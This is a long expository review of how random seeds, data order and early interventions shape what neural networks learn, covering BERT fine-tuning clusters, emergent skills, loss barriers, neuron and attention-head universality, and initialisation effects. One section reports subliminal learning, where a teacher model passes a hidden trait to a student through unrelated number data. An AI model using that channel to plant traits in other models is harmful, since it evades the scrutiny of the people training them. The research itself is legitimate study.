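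In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that the same 100 copies fall into two groups separated by a loss barrier (a rise in loss on the straight line between two models' weights). The 12 copies in the smaller group averaged 10% on the sentences that defeat the word-overlap shortcut, compared with 30% for the other 88. On ordinary pairs, the gap was only half a point. The larger group took more account of sentence structure, but this made it more prone to a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it. By that rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept.

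Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT 100 times to recognise duplicate questions, and tracked the groups during training. Some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, but models well inside either group moved further in, so chance differences early in training could have lasting effects. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the models split much less, with only one of 48 standing apart from the rest.

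All these copies came from a single pretraining run, and McCoy and colleagues conjectured that they would vary more if the pretraining were repeated too. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, made this testable by pretraining BERT 25 times with different initialisations and data orders. Most of the variation in one measure of gender bias came from the pretraining seed rather than later training. This supports the conjecture for that measure, although van der Wal and colleagues' experience with gender bias benchmarks is a reason for caution about such scores.

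Longer pretraining may make fine-tuning more consistent. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer. A forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, uses this comparison to argue that fine-tuning large language models should be path dependent, because they stop pretraining far from convergence, as BERT did. The comparison is weak evidence for this. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its objective and settings, and the loss barriers between its copies were about as high as those between copies of BERT, though they did not separate the copies into groups.

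### Two clusters among models trained from scratch

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoided the shared starting point by training small transformers from random weights. For each model size, they used 200 seeds on an addition task and 250 on a counting task. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers of 40 digits. The counting models, which had to list every number between two given numbers, trained on lists of up to 30 numbers and were tested on lists of 60.

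At many sizes, accuracy on the longer inputs was bimodal, with some runs getting most answers right, others almost none, and few in between. Below a certain size, every run failed. For example, no one-layer counting model could handle longer lists, although all of them were nearly perfect on lists of the length they had trained on. Above that size, a cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly, and the share of runs in it then usually grew gradually with size. However, as Zhao and colleagues widened the counting networks, success became less common before it became more common again. A researcher who trained one model per size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seed.

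Strict scoring can make runs appear to fall into separate clusters. A sum with a 40-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If one run gets each digit right 99% of the time and another 90% of the time, independently for each digit, the first will get about 67% of these sums right and the second about 1.5%. A moderate difference in skill would then look as if one run had the skill and the other lacked it.

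To rule this out, the researchers also used a measure with no pass mark. For each answer, they took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, and then averaged over all the test answers:

error = average over answers of (highest loss on any token in the answer)

The addition runs still formed two clusters when measured by this error, which changes smoothly as a model's probabilities change, so the clusters are not just a product of the scoring. The counting runs formed less distinct clusters because the failures were more spread out.

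In a third experiment, which is closer to language, Zhao and colleagues trained models on artificial English sentences, some of which the model had to turn into questions. The model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. The two rules give the same result for every question in the training data, but they differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct question begins with "Does", but the first rule would begin it with "Doesn't".

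With three layers, the 80 runs formed a single cluster at about 70% accuracy on such sentences. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, so larger networks applied a rule more consistently but did not all learn the same one. The seed decided which rule a network learned, whereas in Hubinger's example of coloured shapes every network resolved the ambiguity in the same way. Including more sentences with nested clauses, which favour the correct rule, made runs more likely to learn it, but some still learned the wrong rule even when all the additional sentences were of that kind.

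### An imitation of repeated pretraining

Training hundreds of language models from scratch would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its final attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU multiple-choice questions. They did this with 80 seeds for each mixture.

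| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or higher |
| Above 20% | All runs around 25% or higher |

Because each question has four options, a model that guesses scores 25%. A score near zero means that the model did not produce a valid option. The split at 10% was therefore mainly between runs that had learned to answer in the required format and runs that had not. Many of the successful runs showed little knowledge of the subjects. The loss on MMLU was also bimodal at 10%, so the split did not depend on how the researchers scored the answers. The training loss, however, formed one smooth cluster.

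This design only imitates separate pretraining. All 80 runs inherited the same weights nearly everywhere, including whatever Qwen had already learned about the subjects of the questions. They also shared any accident in how the lower layers had formed, so the experiment could understate the differences between separate pretraining runs. It could also overstate them, because replacing trained layers with random ones does damage that further training must repair, which ordinary pretraining doesn't involve. The result shows that a random start in a small part of a language model can determine whether it acquires a skill, but not how often this happens when a developer pretrains the whole model again.

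### When each run learns a skill

The PolyPythias provide a more direct test, since their ten runs at each size share no trained weights. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the point in training when each run learned simple tasks. In the repetition task, the prompt contained a string ending in 9, followed by the same string without its last token. A run counted as having the skill if it assigned 9 the highest probability as the next token.

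Among the smaller models, some runs learned this skill and others never did. All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different steps. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The prompt was about as well specified as it could be, so the failures of the smaller models count against the forum prediction at those sizes.

The success of all ten larger runs is only limited evidence of reliability. If each seed had a 10% chance of failing, all ten runs would still succeed about 35% of the time. The main test also used a single prompt. In a follow-up at 410 million parameters, Baherwani and colleagues included only runs that could copy every string in a small set. They report results for seven of the ten runs, so the other three presumably failed on at least one string.

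The skill usually appeared abruptly, when certain attention heads changed what they attended to. An attention head is a unit that selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. For repetition, one important head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. Before that, both had spread their attention almost evenly.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one before it. They imposed the later checkpoint's attention patterns on the earlier one, leaving its weights unchanged. Copying the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the difference in performance. However, the two checkpoints were at most 1,000 steps apart, so the earlier model may already have learned everything else it needed. The same transfer might fail much earlier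 in training. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which tends to make the combined effect look larger.

Experiments with artificial data support the idea that finding the right attention pattern is the slow step. In one task, a small transformer had to learn which input bits determined each output bit. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and different seeds learned the parts of the task in different orders. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right pattern, the models learned almost immediately.

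If a model learns a skill after a random waiting time, the same process can explain both late learning and failure. If a small model had a 0.5% chance of learning the skill in every 1,000 steps, about half of the seeds would still lack it after the 143,000 steps of a PolyPythias run. If a larger model's chance were 3%, only about 1% of seeds would lack the skill at the end, but the time at which the others learned it would still vary by tens of thousands of steps. Real chances probably change during training, so this is only a rough picture.

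The timing also depends on the training recipe in predictable ways. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The researchers fitted a formula for the number of updates before these heads appear:

updates = e^13.54 × (batch size)^−0.470 × (context length)^−0.589

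Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed by about 28%, and doubling the context length reduces it by about a third. These figures are averages from fits to three seeds, and the fitted formula accounts for about 97% of the variation. But the slowest of the tested settings needed about 25 times as many updates as the fastest, so the formula can fit this well even if seeds differ considerably.

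### A failure that every run shares

Some stages of learning recur regardless of the seed, including the dip in accuracy that *Copying Before Suppression* investigates. It occurs on sentences that mention one name twice and another once, which the model should continue with the name mentioned once. For example, if Mary and John go to the store and John then gives someone a drink, the right answer is "Mary". The test compares only the probabilities of the two names, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Early in training, the original Pythia model with 160 million parameters usually gave the repeated name the higher probability, and its accuracy fell to 31.7% before later rising to nearly 100%. Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

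The same dip occurred in all nine other runs the researchers examined at this size. Their accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7%. Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters also showed the dip. The researchers trace it to attention heads that learn to copy the repeated name before the model can effectively suppress it. Changing the seed, the data order or the initialisation did not remove the dip.

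This is evidence that the order of learning has low path dependence, and it is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that the loss on individual tokens changes at similar points in every run. It also shows that a surprising failure in one model is not necessarily caused by its seed, although a developer who found the dip in a single run could easily have thought it was.

Baherwani and colleagues used the same kind of sentence and found that small models often never learned to complete it. The two results are compatible because Baherwani and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the right name to be the most likely of all possible tokens. At the low point of the dip in the original 160-million-parameter model, the right name, such as "Mary", had an average probability of only 1.2% and the repeated name 2.4%, so the model would usually have continued with some other word.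 A run can learn to prefer the right name to the wrong one and still fail the stricter test. Runs may therefore pass through the same stages but differ in how far they get before training ends.

### Whether larger models remove the differences

The forum claim could still be defended if the variation were confined to small models, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the repetition task, the failures disappeared at 160 million parameters. In the Qwen experiment, with 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, all the runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around or above the level of guessing, while the smaller version's runs split into two clusters. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so size was not the only difference. The larger model's runs also split into two clusters when the share of questions was lower.

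Runs of larger models may still differ in the skills they acquire, because as one skill becomes reliable, a harder one may move from impossible to uncertain. If a share p of runs acquires a skill, the chance that two runs differ on it is 2p(1 − p). This is zero when every run fails or every run succeeds, and reaches 50% when half of them succeed. How much two runs of a large model differ therefore depends on how many skills lie in the uncertain range. Small uncertainties could also add up. If a model could acquire 1,000 skills, each with a probability of 99%, two runs would differ on about 20 of them.

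The eight 1.3-billion-parameter runs in *Physics of Language Models* are consistent with this account. Their scores varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They varied more on two tests of finding information in a document, by 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE. Every model tested failed at a task that looks easier. Given one person's year of birth and a statement that a second person was born in the same year, the models did no better than guessing when asked for the second person's year of birth. Runs of this size agree on that task because it is still too hard for all of them.

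Swings of 9 points do not prove that some runs have a skill and others lack it. The scores could lie along a continuum, and eight runs are too few to distinguish that from two clusters. The models may also differ in many small abilities that a single score combines.

There is little evidence from still larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the preliminary training stage consistently improved the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model, by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points across three seeds. Its effect on recalling earlier text word for word was less consistent. Recall improved in two seeds and declined slightly in the third, and the effect was small enough to be ordinary fluctuation between checkpoints.

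Larger models are not always more consistent across fine-tuning runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs for each of two sizes of BERT, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After removing the variation due to the limited set of test questions, the researchers estimated standard deviations of 0.21 and 2.08 points, which means the larger model had about 100 times as much variance. All runs of each size started from the same pretrained model, so these figures do not measure variation between pretraining runs.

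Researchers have measured differences in the skills of separately pretrained language models only at small sizes and mostly on elementary tasks. One such skill appeared in every run they tested above a certain size. The small-scale results make it plausible that as models grow and some skills become reliable, harder ones become the skills that only some runs acquire. For large language models this is still a conjecture, as is the opposite view that nearly all useful skills become reliable. Testing either would require repeated pretraining at several large sizes, with tests that range from skills every run has to skills no run has.

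## Whether runs that predict alike are built alike

Skill tests compare only runs' outputs, so two runs could pass all the same tests and still compute their answers differently. Comparing their weights may not reveal whether they do, because the weights of two separately trained runs can look unrelated even when the runs compute exactly the same thing.

### Why raw weights cannot be compared

In a made-up example, a network has one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the two units' outputs.

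| | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Run B | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Runs A and B both compute the absolute value of a number. They differ only in which unit handles the positive numbers, yet every weight in one is the negative of the corresponding weight in the other, and a network with the average of their weights outputs zero for every input. Swapping run B's units makes its weights identical to run A's without changing what it computes, a property called permutation symmetry. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and the layers of a language model have thousands of units.

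The loss barrier measures how badly such mixtures of two runs perform. It is the largest amount by which the loss of a mixture exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two runs' own losses:

barrier = max over λ of [ loss(λA + (1 − λ)B) − λ loss(A) − (1 − λ) loss(B) ]

A and B are the two sets of weights, and λ goes from 0 to 1. If the loss in the example is the squared error, it is zero for both runs and 4 for the mixture halfway between them, so the barrier is 4. After the swap, the barrier is zero. Researchers therefore try to align the runs before measuring a barrier, by rearranging one to resemble the other as closely as possible without changing its outputs.

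### Aligning separately trained transformers

Reordering units is not enough to align transformers, because they have other symmetries too. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses four kinds of symmetry. Hidden units can change places, as in the example. Attention heads can also change places, or one head can be split into two weaker copies, because the model adds up what the heads produce. Inside a head, some pairs of weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so any invertible change to one can be undone in the other. Finally, the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, can be rotated without changing the output if every layer's weights rotate to match.

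The researchers first chose the reorderings and the rotation that made two models' weights most alike (weight matching). They then adjusted these choices to lower the loss of mixtures of the two models (learned matching).

| Alignment | Barrier, image classifiers | Barrier, small GPT-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Matching the units' activity | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
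| Learned matching, without rotation | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

With a barrier of 4.35 nats, the worst mixture of the two language models typically gives the right token about 1/77 of the probability that the original models give it. With a barrier of 0.41 nats, it gives about two-thirds. Most of the apparent distance between the models therefore came from arbitrary choices of order and rotation.

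The remaining 0.41 could be a real difference between the models or a failure to find the best alignment. A zero-barrier alignment existed for the image classifiers, but learned matching did not find it in 15 passes through the data unless it started from the result of weight matching. The language result also comes from a single pair of six-layer models trained on books, so it provides little evidence of how barriers vary between seeds or with model size.

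Even a barrier of zero would not prove that two runs work in the same way. Take Hubinger's example of blue objects of one shape and red objects of another, and suppose that a network computes a score:

score = a × colour + b × shape

Colour is +1 for blue and −1 for red. Shape is +1 for the shape that blue objects have in training and −1 for the other shape. Run A uses only colour (a = 1, b = 0), and run B uses only shape (a = 0, b = 1). Both runs and every mixture of them give the same scores on the training objects, so the barrier is zero. On a red object with the blue objects' shape, run A gives −1 and run B gives +1.

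A high barrier also does not prove that two models use different mechanisms, since the fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa had high barriers between them but formed no clear groups.

### Weights that drift while outputs settle

The weights of a single run can also change a great deal with little effect on its outputs. Kishino and colleagues tracked five sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, between steps 120,000 and 130,000, near the end of training. They measured how far each model had moved from its starting point at step 120,000, both in its weights and in the log-probabilities it gave to a fixed set of texts. In both cases, the squared distance grew roughly as a power of the elapsed time:

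squared distance ∝ (elapsed steps)^c

The exponent c was between 0.83 and 1.1 for the weights. An exponent of 1 means the squared distance doubles when the time doubles, as in a random walk, where each step is independent of the last. For the outputs, the exponent rose with model size from 0.15 to 0.33. If the elapsed time increases tenfold, the squared distance in weights becomes about 7 to 13 times as large, but the squared distance in outputs, which is proportional to the KL divergence, becomes only 1.4 to 2.1 times as large.

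Kishino and colleagues suggest that the weights can drift with little effect on the outputs, since many settings of the weights correspond to the same function. The loss may also contribute, because training corrects predictions that stray from the data but not changes in the weights that leave the loss unchanged. Under either explanation, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently the models behave. However, the exponents describe movement within one run, so they do not show that separate runs converge on the same outputs.

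### Information, neurons and attention heads

Comparing what the parts of a network do avoids some of the problems with comparing raw weights. The coarsest way to do this is to test whether runs contain the same information. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, sentence structure, sentiment and topic, from the internal representations of the PolyPythias. The results were consistent across seeds. Probe accuracy began to rise around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000.

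The researchers trained new probes for each model and checkpoint, so their results show that the runs contain similar information but not that they store it in the same way. Even within one run, the directions the probes relied on still differed by about 20 degrees between successive checkpoints at the end of training.

Individual neurons match much less often. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated most closely with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation obtained after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) qualified. The share was 4.16%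 in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

The universal neurons usually had clear roles, such as responding when the previous token contained a comma or when the text was about medicine. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five runs, found that over 80% of such neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint examined. It also found that removing them raised the loss significantly, even though they are few.

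The other neurons may still carry the same information across runs, despite the low percentages. Suppose one run has a neuron for formal writing and another for medical writing, while a second run has one neuron that adds these two signals and one that subtracts them. If the signals are independent and vary equally, neither neuron in the first run has a correlation above 0.71 with either neuron in the second, even though the two pairs carry exactly the same information.

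Attention heads are easier to compare, because their attention patterns refer to tokens in the text, not to arbitrary internal axes. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small transformer designs, most of them 50 times with different seeds. They matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, using the cosine similarity of the two heads' attention patterns on 100 prompts. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity in the middle layers also fell as prompts got longer.

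A similarity of 0.70 is a weaker match than it may seem, because attention values are never negative and so even unrelated heads score above zero. Choosing the best of eight candidates raises the score further. The first layer's perfect score may also be partly because its heads are similar to one another, which makes a good match easy to find.

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more consistent across seeds than the heads that write to it, although they used a different similarity measure for it. Different heads may therefore add up to similar results. Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads in the deeper models considerably more consistent across seeds but barely changed how well the models predicted, as measured by perplexity.

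### When and where the same parts appear

A component can form at about the same time in different runs but in different places. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads usually appeared between steps 512 and 2,000, and a single curve based on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest such head across all seeds and sizes. The heads' positions varied considerably more between seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) similarly found, in four seeds of a small model, that maps of how strongly different tokens affected the attention heads had the same overall shape but differed in detail.

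Comparing whole circuits is harder because the methods for finding them are inconsistent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models, using sequences of common and rare tokens. Within a model, the circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections but seemed to perform the same computation. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency returned different circuits. If models trained from two seeds appear to have different circuits, the search may therefore be the cause.

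The same problem affects features found with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler signals. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same language model and could match only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features by direction. So if only 3% of features matched between two language models, that would not be evidence that the models differ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features that recur carry most of the useful signal. It also found that the other features, though individually different each time, together occupy a similar region of the model's activity.

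How similar two models appear also depends on the measure. *SharedSAE* (2026) compared when features were active, not their directions, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the best-matching features of two autoencoders trained on a Qwen3 model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) trained a single set of features on two separately trained models. The method classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost at right angles, which the researchers took to mean that it overestimates what the models have in common. However, separately trained models have no common axes, so a feature could point in unrelated directions in the two models and still have the same function in both.

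### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Further training can reveal internal differences that ordinary text does not. In 2025, Cloud and others reported that a language model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed outputs containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than before. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student had been initialised independently.

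A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that the teacher began with the same weights as the student, and that acquiring the trait moved its weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the number task then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how much each output responds to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between these outputs, it moves the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap of this movement with the teacher's is:

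Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, and may acquire the trait along with the rest of Δ. If the student started from different weights, the same change to its outputs could require quite a different change to its weights, and the argument would give no reason to expect the trait.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which parts of the shared history matter. They fine-tuned 160-million-parameter Pythia models on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and trained control students on numbers from teachers without that preference.

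| What teacher and student share, besides dataset and design | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initialisation but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not initialisation | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gains are increases in the probability of naming the animal. Shared initialisation clearly helped, and sharing the whole pretraining run helped much more. But neither was necessary. Even when the models had different initialisations and data orders, far more students exceeded the controls than chance would explain.

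*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared initialisation is required if training on similar data does not naturally produce the internal structures that link a trait to the numbers. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that training does produce some of these structures. In these Pythia models, numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's retained 40% to 92% of the transfer within a model, so much of the signal was how often the teacher produced each number.

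Other experiments differ on how much the initialisation matters. Tang and colleagues found that, in OLMo models, sharing an initialisation but not a dataset was no better than sharing neither. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, pairs from the same pretrained model had no consistent advantage. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used subliminal learning to improve letter counting. A Qwen student gained 16.8 percentage points from a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

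The effect also depends on how the student is trained and tested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same background instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer while training all the weights, but only with plain stochastic gradient descent. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that transfer is strongest when the models share a pretrained base, and gives decent evidence that it can also occur between models with different bases.

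Tang and colleagues discovered a fault in the PolyPythias runs released as differing only in initialisation. The runs' weights differed at step 0 but had been reset to those of the original Pythia model by step 1, leaving only a trace of the differences in the optimiser's memory. Results that relied on these runs to isolate initialisation, including three of the nine in *Copying Before Suppression*, are therefore not evidence about its effect. The runs that changed the whole seed are unaffected. Tang and colleagues trained new models for their own comparison.

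### Training order inside the model

A model's internal activity can also reflect when it learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages, each with different data, then averaged the model's internal activity on test prompts about each stage's material. In all four runs shown, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. The direction from the fifth average to the sixth was enough to order the first four correctly.

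Kuditipudi and colleagues detected the order of pretraining data in the probabilities that models give to their training text. *Fresh in memory* describes a different kind of trace, in how the model represents a subject and not just how well it remembers a passage. The paper suggests that someone able to fine-tune a model might use this trace to recover information about pretraining order. It demonstrates this only for fine-tuning, though, where six separate stages leave a much clearer sequence than the shuffled documents of pretraining.

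### When internal differences affect behaviour

When two runs give the same outputs on ordinary text, how they compute those outputs matters only if the inputs or the network change. For example, run A, which classifies objects by colour, and run B, which classifies them by shape, disagree on a red object that has the shape of the blue ones. Deleting the colour weight breaks run A but doesn't affect run B. If both runs instead train further on objects of a single shape, labelled by colour, run A has nothing new to learn, while run B must learn to use colour from scratch.

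Two Pythia language models trained with different seeds can have similar losses on ordinary text, but the same list of numbers can change one model's answers about its favourite animal far more than the other's. So a developer who retrains a model and fine-tunes it on the old data can't assume that the side effects will be the same.

An edit designed for one run may not work on another either, because heads with the same function occupy different positions in different seeds. Disabling the head at a given position could remove an unrelated function in the second run. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found a similar limit for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity. Directions taken from a Qwen model and an OLMo model reduced the loss most reliably on text generated by the model they came from. Those models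 differ in much more than their seed, so directions would probably transfer better between two runs of one recipe.

It may be possible to translate an edit from one run to another. Theus and colleagues aligned the residual streams of two models with a single rotation, and in principle the same rotation could convert a steering direction in one run into the corresponding direction in the other. They used the rotation only to mix the models' weights, and the barrier that remained suggests that the translation would be imperfect.

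## What happens when the training path is changed on purpose

The runs compared so far differ by chance. Developers can also change training on purpose, for example by sorting the data or adding a penalty during the first few steps. Such a change can produce a model that no ordinary run would, so comparing seeds cannot measure its effect.

### A penalty for the first 100 steps

Readers of *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, the 2022 post in which Hebbar and Hubinger listed their eight properties, disagreed about what "path dependence" covers. One commenter was willing to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because training gives such repeatable results. Another offered to take the other side of the bet, citing a small experiment.

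The experiment used a two-layer network, 500 units wide, that learned to classify points in a toy dataset. Training it with an L1 penalty gave a different boundary between the classes from training it without one. The penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, multiplied by a constant:

total loss = loss on the data + λ × Σ|weight|

The penalty pushes weights towards zero if they contribute little. The commenter then applied it for only about 100 steps and removed it. The changed boundary persisted for at least 5,000 steps of ordinary training.

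The first commenter replied that a deliberate intervention could very probably move a network to a different solution, but that this was not path dependence if the path makes no difference in ordinary runs. A third commenter suggested that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for specific behaviours, and cited McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT.

The first two commenters could both be right about the facts. Suppose a network has a single weight, whose starting value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loss has valleys at 0 and 10, with a ridge between them at 8. A run ends at 10 only if it starts above 8, which happens about once in 1.6 quadrillion runs. But a temporary penalty only has to push the weight past 8, because the ordinary loss then carries it to 10 and keeps it there.

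The second commenter had also argued that a simple intervention can easily produce an outcome with a probability of about one in 10¹⁵, roughly the chance of flipping 50 heads in a row.

Hebbar and Hubinger list variance across runs and sensitivity to early interventions as separate properties. Agreement among random seeds is evidence only that the variance is low. Running more seeds makes the estimate of the variance more precise, but it doesn't test an early intervention, because every run still starts from the same distribution and follows the same procedure. Disagreement among seeds doesn't establish that training is sensitive to early interventions either. If runs differ mainly because of the last few batches, an early intervention may have no lasting effect.

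The L1 example is a single demonstration on toy data. Once a network classifies its training points well, the loss does little to move the boundary, so the boundary might still have been drifting slowly back after 5,000 steps.

### A change to one weight

Hebbar and Hubinger suggested that if solutions formed stable clusters, further training would return a network to its old solution after a small change to its weights, but a large enough change would move it permanently to another. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested changes of many sizes in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network partway through training and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on identical batches, with all other randomness fixed, so any difference at the end came from the change in weights. They mainly measured the loss barrier between the two copies.

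Most of the experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At the start of training, a nudge of 0.01% of the scale of the initial weights led to a large barrier. Changing a single weight was enough. The same nudges led to much smaller barriers when the researchers applied them 0.5% of the way through training. From halfway through, only very large nudges, about 10% of the initial scale, produced any barrier.

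The picture of stable valleys therefore fits this network later in training but not at the start, when almost any nudge, however small, made a difference. Barriers also grew at nearly the same rate regardless of the nudge's size. This agrees with the observation in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that a small disturbance causes most of the variation between runs. Because the network is so sensitive early on, reusing a seed may not reproduce a run, since graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round the result differently.

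Reordering the units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers, so Kwok and colleagues think the copies had learned different functions, though they acknowledge that a better alignment method might still lower the barriers. Larger batches, a slower initial rise in the learning rate and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable, while weight decay and the Adam optimiser made it less stable. Combining two of the stabilising settings still did not remove the barriers caused by nudges at initialisation.

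The experiments on language models perturbed fine-tuning, starting from saved pretraining checkpoints.

| Model | Type of data | What the researchers perturbed | Effect of longer pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Images | Training from random weights | Not applicable |
| ResNet-50 | Images | Fine-tuning | More stable |
| MultiBERT | Text | Fine-tuning on five tasks | Least stable at the final checkpoint on two tasks |
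| OLMo | Text | Fine-tuning on maths problems | Less stable in some cases |

The MultiBERT checkpoints were taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The last checkpoint was the least stable on two tasks, which involve judging whether one text follows from or answers another, and it also had lower test accuracy on them than the earlier checkpoints. Kwok and colleagues speculate that the model had overfitted its pretraining data after about 100 passes. This explanation may not apply to most large language models, which train on most of their text only once or a few times. Still, the result undermines the idea, suggested by Juneja and colleagues' comparison of BERT with RoBERTa, that longer pretraining reliably makes fine-tuning more consistent.

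These results don't show how sensitive language model pretraining is to a change in one weight. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues provide evidence that some of the randomness in training has little effect on the outcome when a network sees each example only once. In their experiments on images and language, the noise from small batches gave no lasting advantage in this setting, although it can when a network repeats its data. They picture training as noisy steps along one "golden path", the route that noiseless training would take. Their finding is compatible with the butterfly effect, because two networks can perform equally well and still have a barrier between them.

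### How long the initial scale matters

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, made a large deliberate change at the start instead of a tiny one. They multiplied the random starting weights of image classifiers by factors from 0.1 to 2.5, trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their accuracy on new images. They define initialisation memory as the difference between the best and worst factors, after averaging over ten seeds for each:

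memory = highest average accuracy − lowest average accuracy

With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. All these networks classified more than 99.5% of their training images correctly, so the difference was not visible in their training accuracy. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed the gap.

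| Training method, batches of 128 | Memory, percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 100 times higher | 8.1 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| SGD, learning rate 10 times higher, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
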